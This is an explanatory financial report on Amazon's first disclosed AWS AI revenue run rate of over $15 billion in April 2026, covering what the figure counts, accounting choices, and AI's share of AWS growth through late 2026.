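# Amazon's first AI revenue figure for AWS: the $15 billion run rate of April 2026

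## What did Amazon disclose in April 2026, and why was it new?

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, rents computing power, storage, databases and other software to organisations that would otherwise have to run their own data centres. In recent years it has also sold them AI services, including access to machines with AI chips and to trained AI models. In its fourth-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported 2025 AWS revenue of $128.7 billion, about 18% of the company's sales, and operating income of $45.6 billion, about 57% of its total.

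In his annual letter to shareholders, published on April 9, 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that "AWS's AI revenue run rate is over $15 billion in Q1 2026" and "ascending rapidly". He compared this with the $58 million run rate that AWS had three years after its commercial launch. He gave no growth rate for the AI figure and did not say which services it covers.

Amazon had never before disclosed a dollar figure for this business. Reuters' *Amazon cloud unit's annualized AI revenue exceeds $15 billion, CEO Jassy says* (2026) described the disclosure as the company's first numbers on the business, and GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, also noted that Amazon had not previously reported this type of AI revenue figure.

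### Run rate, revenue and forecast

A run rate is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a year, such as a quarter's revenue multiplied by four. AWS had revenue of $37.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to the results that Amazon (2026) published on April 29, so its run rate was about $150 billion. Multiplying the previous quarter's $35.6 billion by four gives the $142 billion that Jassy used for AWS in the letter.

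Both numbers are run rates, not a full year's revenue. AWS's revenue for 2025 was about $13 billion below its year-end run rate, because its revenue was lower in the earlier quarters. In a steadily growing business, the run rate is always higher than revenue over the past twelve months, and faster growth widens the gap.

This matters more for AI than for AWS as a whole. A run rate of $15 billion equals about $3.75 billion of revenue a quarter. If AI revenue had doubled at a steady pace over the preceding year, the four quarters to March 2026 would add up to roughly $11.8 billion, or less if growth had been faster. So $15 billion is probably several billion more than AWS's AI services had yet brought in over any twelve months.

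A run rate is also not a forecast, because multiplying a quarter's sales by four assumes that they stay at that level. The first version of the Reuters report (Sophia, 2026) confused the two, giving $142 billion as the sales that AWS was "expected to hit" in 2026. AWS would have exceeded that figure even if its sales had stayed at their first-quarter level for the rest of the year. They kept growing, and Amazon (2026) reported a run rate of $184 billion for the third quarter.

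Amazon publishes its forecasts as ranges labeled as guidance, but the AI figure in the letter had no range. In February, for example, Amazon forecast company-wide net sales of $173.5 billion to $178.5 billion for the first quarter, and the result was $181.5 billion.

Jassy did not specify the period used to calculate the run rate. "In Q1 2026" could mean revenue for the whole quarter times four or revenue for March times twelve. For example, if monthly revenues were $1.15 billion, $1.25 billion and $1.35 billion, the first method would give $15.0 billion and the second $16.2 billion. Internet Retailing's *Amazon CEO reveals AI revenue, dismisses spending doubts*, a later version of the Reuters report, similarly cautions that a run rate depends heavily on the period used, so one company's figure does not compare directly with another's.

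### What Amazon had said before

Through 2024 and 2025, Amazon said AWS's AI business had a multibillion-dollar revenue run rate that was growing at triple-digit percentages. Triple-digit growth means at least doubling within a year, but "multibillion-dollar" could mean $3 billion or $30 billion. Shareholders therefore could not compare the AI business with AWS's total revenue or with Amazon's spending on data centres.

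In its April 2025 shareholder letter, Amazon was more exact about AWS's total revenue than about its AI revenue. *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy's 2024 Letter to Shareholders* (Jassy and Quinn, 2025) presents the letter with a cloud consultant's sardonic notes. The letter opens with AWS's revenue rising from $91 billion to $108 billion in a year, and notes that it had been $4.6 billion ten years earlier. On AI, Jassy wrote about what customers were doing with it. He said that early uses, in areas such as customer service and translation, were "saving companies a lot of money", which describes customers' costs rather than AWS's income.

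By February 2026 Amazon was publishing dollar figures for several products related to AI, but it withheld a total for the AI services that AWS sells until April. Its fourth-quarter release gave a run rate of over $10 billion for two of its own chips: Trainium, which does AI work, and Graviton, a general-purpose processor. It gave $1 billion for Connect, an AWS product for call centres that Amazon describes as an AI tool. It also credited Rufus, the AI shopping assistant in Amazon's store, with helping to bring in nearly $12 billion of additional annualised sales. Sophia's description of the April figure as Amazon's first disclosure of "direct financial returns" from AI is therefore a little too broad.

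Microsoft, the next largest cloud company, had already reported that its AI business had a run rate of $13 billion for late 2024.

### What investors had been asking

Reuters wrote that the disclosure followed "years of wait from investors and analysts". The record supports "wait" better than it would support saying they had asked for the figure. Analysts did press Jassy in public about AWS's growth and Amazon's spending, but no one asked outright for an AI revenue figure in either of the exchanges on record.

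The sharpest of them came on July 31, 2025, on the call after Amazon's second-quarter results. AWS had grown 18% over the year, while Microsoft had reported 34% growth for its cloud unit Azure and Google's parent Alphabet 32% for Google Cloud. Both rivals were smaller, with Azure at around two-thirds of AWS's revenue and Google Cloud at less than half. Amazon's shares were already falling in after-hours trading. Brian Nowak, an analyst at the bank Morgan Stanley, warned Jassy that his questions were "a little tough". *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy unleashed a meticulous 8-minute defense of AWS' standing* (Del Rey, 2025) recounts that Nowak asked Jassy to rebut the view on Wall Street that AWS was falling behind in generative AI and losing share to its peers. Nowak also asked why investors should not expect AWS's growth to speed up in the second half of the year, given all the AI services it now sold.

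Jassy spoke for eight minutes without directly saying whether growth would accelerate. He argued that it was still early because a few very large AI applications accounted for much of the usage, while most companies building on AWS were still small users. As those companies grew, he said, more of the spending would shift from training models to inference, which means running trained models to produce answers. Customers would want to do that close to the data and applications they already kept on AWS. He also said that Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from several developers, was "growing very substantially".

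He gave a dollar figure only for AWS as a whole, a run rate of $123 billion, though an AI figure would have been the natural reply to a question about falling behind in AI. The omission does not show that AI revenue was low. A company may withhold a figure because it is small, but also because it is hard to define or because publishing it once would lead people to expect it every quarter.

### February: the cost without the income

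The pressure grew on February 5, 2026, when Amazon published its fourth-quarter results and a plan to spend about $200 billion that year on capital expenditure, which covers long-lived assets such as land, data centres, chips and networking equipment. Bloomberg's *Amazon Falls Most Since August on $200 Billion Spending Vow* (2026) compared the plan with the roughly $130 billion Amazon had spent in 2025 and the roughly $150 billion analysts had expected for 2026. Jassy said the money would go "predominantly" to AWS, and that most of AWS's share was for AI. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left from operations after purchases of property and equipment, had already dropped from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025.

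The shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading that evening, GeekWire reported. They partly recovered to close the next day at $210.32, down 5.55%, according to *Stock Market Update*. This was still the largest fall in six months, according to Bloomberg. The fall did not reflect the wider market, since Reuters' *Dow hits 50,000, Nvidia soars as traders focus on AI spending* (2026) records a sharp rise in the S&P 500 on the same day. Shares in chipmakers, which stood to receive part of Amazon's $200 billion, soared.

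The spending plan may not have been the only reason for the fall, because Amazon had also missed Wall Street's profit expectations. Special charges, including a tax settlement in Italy and severance costs, had reduced operating income by about $2.4 billion. Amazon's guidance for first-quarter operating income was also lukewarm, with a midpoint of $19.0 billion compared with $18.4 billion a year earlier.

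E*TRADE (2026) reported that Amazon's shares fell 12% over the whole week, their worst week in a decade. Friday's 5.55% drop accounts for less than half of that. The shares had already lost about 7% between Monday and Thursday's close, before investors could react to the $200 billion plan.

Still, analysts wanted to talk about the spending. According to *Amazon's 2025 Annual Report*, by the blogger ontheseams, they asked Jassy twice on the February call whether there were any guardrails on it, and he answered, in effect, that the opportunity was unique. Investors now had a cost for Amazon's AI build-out, but for its AI income they had only the word "multibillion". In March, Reuters reported that Jassy had told an internal staff meeting that AI could help AWS reach $600 billion in annual sales, double his earlier estimate. Unlike a run rate, that figure was a projection, and it didn't show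 what AI was earning at the time.

### The letter of April 9

Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, wrote its first shareholder letter in 1997, and the company still appends that letter to each new one. Jassy became chief executive in 2021, and the 2026 letter was his fifth. In a shareholder letter, unlike a results release, the chief executive picks the subjects and makes an argument. Jassy argued that Amazon was not spending $200 billion "on a hunch", a line GeekWire took as the thesis of the whole letter. As evidence of demand, he cited the AI run rate and said customers had already committed to a substantial portion of what AWS's 2026 spending would build.

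The letter appeared before the market opened. Reuters reported that the shares were up 1.5% in premarket trading, and the later version of its report had them up 4.5%. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy highlights AI growth in annual shareholder letter* (2026), published after the close, put the day's rise at more than 5%.

Part of Amazon's jump came from a rise in the wider market. Stocks rose that day on hopes for peace in the Middle East, as Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as Middle East peace talks lift sentiment* (2026) reported. But the S&P 500 gained only 0.62% and the Nasdaq 0.83% (Financial News, 2026), and Amazon's own jump contributed to both. That leaves more than four percentage points to be explained by news about Amazon itself.

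The $15 billion figure was only part of that news. In the same letter, Jassy disclosed that Amazon's chips business had passed a run rate of $20 billion, which Reuters presented as a doubling since February. (The April figure includes Nitro networking cards, which the February disclosure did not mention.) He also raised the possibility of selling those chips to outside customers, and said that two large customers had tried to buy all of AWS's Graviton capacity for the year. SiliconANGLE pointed to the new data on AWS's AI business as a reason for the rise. In the later Reuters version, Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management, which holds Amazon shares, called the AI run rate "a strong validation" of AWS's strategy.

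Barchart adds two causes from outside the letter: a pharmacy partnership and a drop in energy prices. The partnership, between Amazon's pharmacy and the drugmaker Eli Lilly for same-day delivery of a weight-loss pill, may have helped a little. The energy explanation is doubtful because oil prices rose that Thursday, according to the Associated Press' *US stocks rise and oil prices trim their gains* (2026). The letter as a whole remains the most likely cause of most of the gain. The separate effects of the AI figure, the chips and the customer commitments cannot be determined from the share price, since investors learned of all three at once.

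### The results of April 29

Twenty days after the letter, Amazon published its first-quarter results. AWS had grown 28%, its fastest pace in 15 quarters. Free cash flow over the previous twelve months had shrunk again, to $1.2 billion, and Amazon again named AI investment as the main reason. On the call that afternoon, Jassy repeated the letter's comparison between AWS's AI business and the $58 million run rate AWS had in its early years.

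The highlights in the written release include the chips run rate of over $20 billion and a 170% rise in customer spending on Bedrock from the previous quarter, but not the AI run rate. Amazon reports its revenue in three segments, North America, International and AWS, and AI is not one of them. Investors could therefore track the $15 billion figure from quarter to quarter only if Jassy chose to update it.

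## What does the $15 billion count, and what does it leave out?

Amazon does not appear to have published a definition of AWS's AI revenue. Jassy gave the figure in one sentence of his letter, without saying which services it included. In its second-quarter results in July 2026, Amazon raised the figure to more than $25 billion and attributed it to "AWS's AI business", but again did not list the services. Readers have to infer what the figure covers from Jassy's remarks, Amazon's accounting policies and outside analysts' estimates.

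### A figure outside the accounts

US accounting rules require a public company to report sales and profit for each of its segments, the parts of the business whose results its management reviews separately. AI is not a segment at Amazon. Amazon's 2025 annual report also breaks down sales by type of product, such as online stores, advertising and subscriptions, but AWS is a single line there too.

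Auditors examine Amazon's segment figures every year as part of the financial statements, but they give no opinion on a number in a shareholder letter. So nobody outside Amazon has had to agree with how it separates AI revenue from other computing revenue. Securities law forbids materially misleading statements, audited or not, but this figure is hard to prove wrong because Amazon hasn't stated what counts as AI revenue.

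Amazon can also change which services it counts as AI. A company that redraws its segments generally has to restate earlier periods to match, so that investors can still compare them, but Amazon has no such duty for its AI figure. If AWS had moved a service with $2 billion of yearly sales into the AI category between April and July, the run rate would have risen from $15 billion to $17 billion without customers buying anything more, and outsiders would have mistaken the change for growth. There is no sign that this happened, and when Amazon added Nitro cards to its chips run rate, it said so.

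Readers can also confuse the AI figure with the much larger run rates for AWS as a whole. Amazon (2025) reported AWS sales of $33.0 billion for the third quarter of 2025, or $132 billion a year, and the annual equivalent for the first quarter of 2026 is $150 billion. Each is roughly nine or ten times the April AI figure. In July, Jassy announced in one sentence that the AI and chips businesses had each passed $25 billion, so readers can confuse those two figures as well. They overlap, since a customer who rents a Trainium machine probably adds to both.

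### Which services are in it?

Just after giving the figure, Jassy named products that he said draw customers to AWS for AI, including SageMaker, for building models; Bedrock, for running them; and several tools for agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks. His list may not match what the figure counts. One item, Strands, is open-source software that developers can use without buying it from AWS. The list also omits rented machines with Nvidia chips, although Jassy wrote later in the letter that Nvidia's chips had done virtually all AI work so far.

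The table gives the most likely position of each source of revenue.

| Source of revenue | What the customer pays for | Part of the $15 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock | Use of AI models from several developers | Confirmed |
| EC2 machines with Nvidia or Trainium chips | Computing time | Likely, and close to certain |
| SageMaker | Tools and computing for building models | Likely |
| Kiro, Quick and other agents | Ready-made AI software | Likely, amount unknown |
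| Alexa and Amazon's shopping assistant | Nothing to AWS: this is Amazon's own use | Unknown, probably excluded |

Jassy's own statements support only Bedrock's inclusion in the figure. He called it AWS's primary inference service in the letter, and in October he said that inference brought in most of AWS's AI revenue. In *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) put Bedrock's run rate at about $5.5 billion, or 37% of AWS's AI revenue. Since 37% of $15 billion is $5.55 billion, they seem to have divided up Jassy's figure, so their estimate is not an independent check on the total.

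If Bedrock brought in $5.5 billion, about $9.5 billion must have come from something else, and machine rental is the only obvious candidate of that size. AWS rents out computing capacity, including machines with AI chips, through a service called EC2. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that this kind of rental dominated AWS's AI business in early 2025, with Bedrock making up only 9%. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expected to pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $80 billion through 2029 to run Claude on their servers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029*, which cites the news site The Information. It would be odd for Amazon to leave such payments out of its AI revenue figure.

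Even so, customers also use machines with Nvidia's AI chips for scientific simulation and video rendering. AWS bills for the machine, so the simplest way for Amazon to count AI revenue would be by type of chip, which would include revenue from some work unrelated to AI.

AWS launched SageMaker in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, but Jassy's comparison with AWS's early years measures AI's growth from about 2023. If he counted all of SageMaker's sales, part of the $15 billion comes from a business that was already running by then, and the comparison slightly overstates how fast AI has grown.

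The figure probably includes the agents, because AWS sells them as AI products and Jassy presented them that way. The agents include Kiro, which writes software, and Quick, an assistant for office work. Amazon reported that use of Kiro tripled in the second quarter of 2026 but did not disclose its revenue.

Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and the shopping assistant in its store also use a lot of AI computing. Amazon has said in past annual reports that its segments record no revenue from one another, so the retail business's use of AWS should add nothing to AWS's sales. Amazon counts money from shoppers as revenue for its retail segments, and it categorizes Prime membership fees as non-AWS subscriptions. The AI figure could include internal use only if Amazon departed from its usual accounting and assigned that use a notional price.

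### Inference and training

On Amazon's third-quarter results call of October 29, 2026, Jassy said that inference made up "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue and that large companies were still very early in using inference at scale, according to *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) in the trade publication CRN. The inference share is the closest Amazon has come to breaking down the AI figure. AI revenue was much larger by then than in April, so this share does not give the split within the original $15 billion.

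AWS can also earn money from inference outside Bedrock. Anthropic, for example, can rent Trainium machines to answer its own customers' questions, then use the same machines the following week to train a new model. AWS bills for computing time in both cases, so Amazon's split between inference and training probably depends in part on estimates or on what its customers report.

The split matters because spending on training depends on the plans of a fairly small number of developers, while spending on inference rises as people use the finished models. The October statement fits the shift toward inference that Jassy had predicted in July 2025, but he gave no earlier percentage, so the size of any shift is unknown. Estimates for Bedrock by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also suggest a shift toward inference. They estimate that its share of AI revenue rose from 9% to 37% in a year, and forecast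 that it would reach 53% in the second quarter of 2026.

### Gross or net?

When a customer uses Claude through Bedrock, AWS sends the bill and shares the money with Anthropic. Accountants therefore have to decide whether AWS is the principal, which sells the service itself, or an agent, which arranges a sale for another company. A principal records the whole price as revenue (gross accounting), while an agent records only the part it keeps (net accounting). In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), the accounting professor Francine McKenna says the test depends on who really controls the client relationship and is ultimately responsible for delivering the product.

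Take a customer who pays $100 to use Claude on Bedrock. Press reports quoted by Parekh, in *AI*, have Anthropic paying AWS for the computing and then handing over half of the gross profit that remains. Suppose that the computing charge is $40. That leaves $60, which the companies split evenly, so AWS keeps $70 and Anthropic $30. Suppose also that AWS spends $30 on chips, electricity and other running costs. (The $40 and the $30 of running costs are invented for the example.)

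| | Gross accounting | Net accounting |
|---|---|---|
| AWS's revenue | $100 | $70 |
| Anthropic's share, as a cost to AWS | $30 | None |
| AWS's running costs | $30 | $30 |
| AWS's profit | $40 | $40 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 40% | 57% |

AWS makes the same profit either way. Gross accounting makes the business look bigger, and net accounting makes it look more profitable.

The evidence favours net accounting for Claude. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that under Bedrock's public terms, Anthropic is the seller and AWS sends the invoice. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic records the full amount that customers pay and treats the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing cost. In accounting, the principal is ordinarily the company that controls the service before the customer receives it. If that is Anthropic,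 AWS should ordinarily be the agent. Net accounting would also match Amazon's practice in its store, where it is not the seller of record for other merchants' goods and its revenue from those sales consists of commissions and related fees.

None of this is confirmation from Amazon. McKenna told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the regulator.

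AWS may count sales of other models on Bedrock differently. It would record the full $100 for a model of its own. Axios reports that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, counts only its share of some sales made through partners such as Microsoft, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe OpenAI's newer arrangement with AWS as similar to Anthropic's. They estimate that at least 80% to 90% of Bedrock's customers use Anthropic's models, so the treatment of Claude matters most for the April figure.

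If Bedrock's $5.5 billion is net revenue, all of it from Claude, and AWS keeps $70 of every $100, as in the example, then customers were paying at a rate of roughly $7.9 billion a year. Gross accounting would have raised AWS's AI run rate by about $2.4 billion, to $17.4 billion. That difference is sizeable, but it wouldn't change the overall scale of the business.

Adding up the AI industry's reported revenue can also count the same money twice. In the example, Anthropic reports $100 of revenue and AWS reports $70, although the customer paid only $100. Amazon's 170% increase for Bedrock in the first quarter measured customer spending, which may grow at a different rate from the revenue AWS records. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues understand the Claude agreement to include performance hurdles, so AWS's share may change as sales grow.

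### The core services that AI customers also buy

AI customers also buy AWS's core services, meaning ordinary computing, storage, databases and networking. Jassy wrote in the letter that customers who expand their use of AI "consume a lot of additional non-AI services", which implies that the $15 billion excludes those services.

An insurer might build an agent to handle claims. The agent fetches a photograph and a policy from storage, looks up the customer in a database, sends everything to a model on Bedrock, runs a short program to calculate the payment and logs each step. What the insurer pays for the model call is AI revenue, but what it pays for the storage, the database, running the program and logging is probably core revenue, even though it would not have bought those services without the agent.

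Developers of AI models create the same kind of demand. Reinforcement learning, one method of improving a model, has the model attempt many tasks and rewards the successful attempts. When the task is to write software, each attempt has to be run and checked, which ordinary processors can do. Millward reports that on the October call, Jassy named reinforcement learning and agent tools among the reasons AI customers use more computing, storage and networking. According to *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), AI demand had already driven growth in AWS's core business in the second quarter.

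To that extent, the AI figure understates how much AI adds to AWS's revenue. Amazon has not quantified the effect and would struggle to do so reliably, because it would have to estimate how much storage or computing each customer would have bought without AI. Many of these customers were using AWS long before they used it for AI.

Some purchases are hard to classify as either AI or core revenue. In April 2026 Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years to AWS technologies, covering both Trainium and the general-purpose Graviton chips. Amazon could count the whole contract as AI revenue, since the customer is an AI company, or count only the Trainium part. In July Amazon announced what it called "serverless infrastructure for agentic AI", which included new versions of its search service and of Lambda, its long-established service for running customers' code. Both began as core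 services, and Amazon now sells them for AI.

### Ordinary computing under an AI label

Those new versions also show how the figure could be too high. A company whose investors want evidence of AI income has a reason to define it broadly, and AWS has added AI features to many older products. Connect, the call-centre product with a $1 billion run rate, went on sale in 2017. If the April figure includes all of Connect, the product makes up about 7% of it. AWS's AI revenue would then include payments from call centres that use Connect mainly to route phone calls.

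Small decisions about what to count as AI have a large effect on the AI figure because the core business is so much bigger. AWS as a whole had a run rate of $150 billion and AI had $15 billion, which leaves about $135 billion for core services. Relabelling 1% of that as AI would add $1.35 billion to AI revenue, an increase of 9%.

There is no evidence that Amazon has relabelled revenue in this way, and Jassy's reference to "non-AI services" suggests that the company does distinguish them from AI services. But even an honest division would count existing spending that moves to AI services as AI revenue, along with new spending. For example, a retailer might replace a search engine running on ordinary EC2 machines with one that uses a model on Bedrock. If its AWS bill stays at $1 million a year, AWS's AI revenue rises by up to $1 million and its core revenue falls by the same amount.

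## How large is AI within AWS, and how fast is it growing?

AI made up about a tenth of AWS's revenue in early 2026. Its $15 billion run rate was 10.0% of AWS's $150 billion run rate for the first quarter of 2026, the same period as the AI figure. The share is 10.6% if calculated from the $142 billion run rate that Amazon gave for AWS in the shareholder letter, but that figure was for the fourth quarter of 2025.

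### A month or a quarter

The 10.0% figure is based on the assumption that Amazon multiplied a full quarter's AI revenue by four. If Amazon instead multiplied March's AI revenue by twelve, the $15 billion overstates the quarter's annualized AI revenue, because sales were rising.

AI revenue was growing fast enough that it matters whether the $15 billion run rate was based on March alone or on the whole quarter. Amazon reported a run rate of $25 billion three months later, which implies average growth of almost 19% a month. If the $15 billion was March revenue multiplied by twelve, March brought in $1.25 billion. At the same pace of growth, February would have brought in about $1.05 billion and January about $0.89 billion. The quarter's total would then be about $3.2 billion, for a run rate of $12.8 billion, and AI's share of AWS revenue would drop to 8.5%.

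The choice of method could have changed the AI figure by 17%, but it would have changed the run rate for AWS as a whole by only about 4%, because AWS was growing by about 4% a month at the time.

### The update in July

On July 30, 2026, Amazon reported with its second-quarter results that AWS's AI run rate was more than $25 billion and growing at "triple-digit percentages year-over-year". AWS's total run rate was $169 billion by then, so AI's share had risen to about 15% in one quarter.

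The table shows the AI figures alongside AWS's results. The revenue for the second quarter of 2025 comes from Gerut (2026), *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, and the growth rate for the third quarter of 2025 comes from Constellation Research's *AWS Q3 revenue growth accelerates to 20%, best growth since 2022*.

| Quarter | AWS revenue | Growth over a year | AWS run rate | AI run rate | AI's share |
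|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | $30.9 billion | 18% | $123 billion | "Multibillion" | Unknown |
| Q3 2025 | $33.0 billion | 20% | $132 billion | "Multibillion" | Unknown |
| Q4 2025 | $35.6 billion | 24% | $142 billion | "Multibillion" | Unknown |
| Q1 2026 | $37.6 billion | 28% | $150 billion | Over $15 billion | About 10% |
| Q2 2026 | $42.2 billion | 37% | $169 billion | Over $25 billion | About 15% |
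| Q3 2026 | $46.0 billion | 39% | $184 billion | None reported | Unknown |

AWS's AI run rate rose 67% in a single quarter, from $15 billion to $25 billion. Four such quarters would multiply it almost eightfold, so "triple-digit" growth, which starts at a doubling, only loosely describes the recent pace.

The 67% is uncertain because Amazon gave both figures as minimums. The rise would be 52% if the actual run rates were $16.5 billion and just over $25 billion, and 87% if they were just over $15 billion and $28 billion. The second run rate probably exceeded its stated minimum by more than the first did. In VectorShift's transcript of the July call, Jassy first says that the AI run rate is "now also over $25 billion", and later tells an analyst that it is "well over" that amount.

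The word "now" again leaves it unclear whether the figure is based on a month or a quarter. If Amazon multiplied the whole first quarter by four in April, but June alone by twelve in July, part of the rise came from the change of method. Measured the same way both times, AI revenue would still have grown by about 47%.

### How much of AWS's growth came from AI?

AWS's revenue was $11.3 billion higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The July figures put limits on how much of that increase came from AI.

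A run rate of $25 billion is $6.25 billion of revenue a quarter. AI revenue had at least doubled in a year, so it was at most about $3.1 billion in the second quarter of 2025. AI therefore added at least $3.1 billion. The most it could have added is $6.25 billion, if AWS had no AI revenue a year earlier. AI thus accounted for between 28% and 55% of AWS's growth.

Neither end of the range is likely. Amazon was describing its AI run rate as multibillion in 2025, so AI revenue was at least $0.5 billion a quarter by then. That lowers the top of the range to about 51%. At the bottom end, the run rate would have been $12.5 billion in the second quarter of 2025 and $15 billion three quarters later. That 20% rise does not fit the triple-digit annual growth Amazon was claiming during that period.

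A more plausible estimate assumes that AI revenue doubled every year until the first quarter of 2026 and then jumped. In that case, the run rate would have been about $8.9 billion in the second quarter of 2025, and AI would have added about $4.0 billion to quarterly revenue over the following year, or 36% of AWS's growth.

AI's contribution to AWS's growth looks larger over the most recent quarter alone. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, AI revenue rose by $2.5 billion, from about $3.75 billion to $6.25 billion. Total AWS revenue rose by $4.6 billion, so AI supplied about 54% of the growth.

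These estimates all use $25 billion, although Jassy said "well over" that amount. The next table shows how they change if the real figure was higher. It keeps the first-quarter run rate at $15 billion, and its range for the year covers every case from AI revenue doubling to AI revenue growing from zero.

| AI run rate in Q2 2026 | AI's share of AWS revenue | AI's part of AWS growth over the year | AI's part of AWS growth since Q1 |
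|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | 15% | 28% to 55% | 54% |
| $27.5 billion | 16% | 30% to 61% | 68% |
| $30 billion | 18% | 33% to 66% | 82% |

The last column is the most sensitive to rounding because it depends on the difference between two rounded numbers. A higher first-quarter figure would lower it. With $17 billion in the first quarter and $27.5 billion in the second, AI's share is 57%. "About half" is a fair summary of the quarter, though the true share could be further above half than below it.

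### The rest of AWS sped up too

If AI brought in $6.25 billion in the second quarter of 2026, core services brought in about $36 billion. If AI's run rate a year earlier was $8.9 billion, as estimated, core revenue in the second quarter of 2025 was about $28.7 billion, and it grew by 25% over the following year. The wider limits on AI revenue put core growth between 18% and 29%. Even the low end is about the same as the 18% growth of AWS as a whole, including AI, in the second quarter of 2025.

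That conclusion is weaker if AI's run rate was much above $25 billion, because for a given AWS total, more AI revenue means less core revenue. At $30 billion, core growth could have been as low as 14%.

In the July call, Jassy said the core was growing because large companies were moving more of their computing out of their own data centres and because AI was "pulling along core", as AI customers bought more ordinary computing. Amazon's finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, also described a "strong linkage" between spending on AI and on core services, and expected it to strengthen.

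If they are right, AI caused more than the estimated 36% of AWS's growth, but Amazon has published nothing that shows how much more.

### No new AI figure in October

Amazon does not appear to have updated the AI run rate with its third-quarter results on October 29, 2026. Jassy included the AI figure in his statement in the July release, but in his October statement he gave a run rate only for AWS as a whole, at $184 billion. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reported Jassy's forecasts for AWS from the call but no AI run rate.

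Amazon also published other measures of AI growth. Fortune 500 companies, the 500 largest in the US by revenue, spent nearly seven times as much on Bedrock as they had a year earlier. The number of tokens Bedrock processed, the small pieces of text that models read and write, was up nearly 17 times. According to Millward, Jassy also called Bedrock the fastest-growing multibillion-dollar service in AWS's history. These figures can't be converted into a dollar total for AI, because Amazon gave no starting amounts and Bedrock is only one part of the business.

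AWS's quarterly revenue rose by $3.8 billion between the second and third quarters, which still allows a rough estimate of AI revenue. If AI again accounted for half of the increase, its quarterly revenue reached about $8.15 billion, a run rate of about $33 billion and 18% of AWS revenue. If AI accounted for all of it, the run rate was about $40 billion.

AWS revenue grew 39.3% year over year in the third quarter, its fastest rate in nearly five years. But AWS added less revenue than in the second quarter, when it added $4.6 billion, which Jassy said was about 80% more than its largest previous quarterly increase. The annual growth rate still rose because the comparison was easier, as AWS had added only $2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

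### "Nearly 260 times larger"

In his letter, Jassy called AI's run rate "nearly 260 times larger" than the $58 million AWS had three years after its commercial launch. That is correct, since $15 billion divided by $58 million is about 259.

The $58 million is harder to check, because Amazon did not report AWS's revenue separately in those years. AWS began selling storage and computing in 2006, so three years after launch is 2009. Amazon later disclosed that AWS had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2014. To get there from $58 million in five years, revenue had to grow by about 140% a year. That is possible for a new business, but unusual enough that the $58 million may not cover everything AWS sold in 2009. Even if the true figure was four times as high, AI's run rate was still about 65 times larger.

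The start of each three-year period is open to some argument. Thurrott's *Amazon CEO Tries to Explain $200 Billion in AI Spending to Shareholders* dates AWS's launch to 2002, but Jassy wrote of a commercial launch, and Amazon was not yet renting out storage or computing in 2002. The 2006 date fits Jassy's wording better.

Jassy dated the AI figure only as "three years into this AI wave". If the wave began with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the first quarter of 2026 ended three years and four months later. If AI revenue doubled over the year to the end of that quarter, the run rate at the three-year mark was about $11.9 billion, or roughly 205 times AWS's at the same point.

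A larger problem with the comparison is that the $15 billion may include SageMaker, which AWS launched in 2017. If it does, part of the AI business was more than eight years old when Jassy compared it with AWS three years after launch. To compare the two from their actual starting points, Amazon would have to publish its AI revenue from before ChatGPT.

AI also had an advantage that AWS lacked in 2009. By 2023, AWS had an established sales force and a very large number of customers who already kept their data and applications there, which Jassy gives as a reason for AI's growth. These customers can add Bedrock to their existing AWS bills. Early AWS had to persuade companies to rent computing from a retailer, and many of them had never used a cloud service.

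Inflation matters less. US consumer prices rose by roughly half between 2009 and early 2026, so $58 million then is worth about $87 million in 2026 money, which lowers the ratio from 259 to about 170.

A more important difference is how much Amazon could invest. Over the twelve months to March 2026, it spent $151 billion on property and equipment, about ten times the AI run rate at the end of that period. Some of the money went to warehouses, satellites and core services, but Amazon named AI as the main reason for the increase. Early AWS could not have had investment on this scale, because Amazon's total sales in 2009 were about $24.5 billion. Part of the 260-fold difference in revenue therefore reflects Amazon's greater capacity to invest, and revenue alone doesn't show which business earned more per dollar invested.

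The comparison shows that AI reached a large scale quickly, even by the standards of AWS, which itself grew quickly. AWS reached $4.6 billion of annual revenue in 2014, its ninth year on sale. AI had a run rate more than three times as high after about three years, or after eight counting from SageMaker's launch.

The comparison with AWS in 2009 doesn't show how AI will grow from here. AI is starting at 260 times the size, so it has much less room to grow by the same multiple. AWS's run rate in the third quarter of 2026 was about 3,200 times the $58 million of 2009. The same growth from $15 billion would bring AI to about $48 trillion, more than the annual output of the US economy.

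### Forecasts of 40% growth and $1 trillion

With the October results, Jassy forecast that AWS would grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. He also said that AWS could reach $1 trillion in annual revenue in the next five to ten years. Jassy made the same prediction for Amazon's stores, and no company has yet reached that level (Bishop, 2026, *Andy Jassy's prediction*).

Jassy's forecasts for AWS rose quickly during 2026. In March he reportedly told staff that AWS could reach $600 billion. On the July call he said it had "the potential" to reach $1 trillion, without giving a date. In October he added a date. He said in the written release that Amazon "may" have two trillion-dollar businesses, but according to D'Innocenzio's account of the call, he expected AWS to reach $1 trillion.

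None of this is part of Amazon's formal guidance, which covers sales and operating income for the whole company over the next quarter only.

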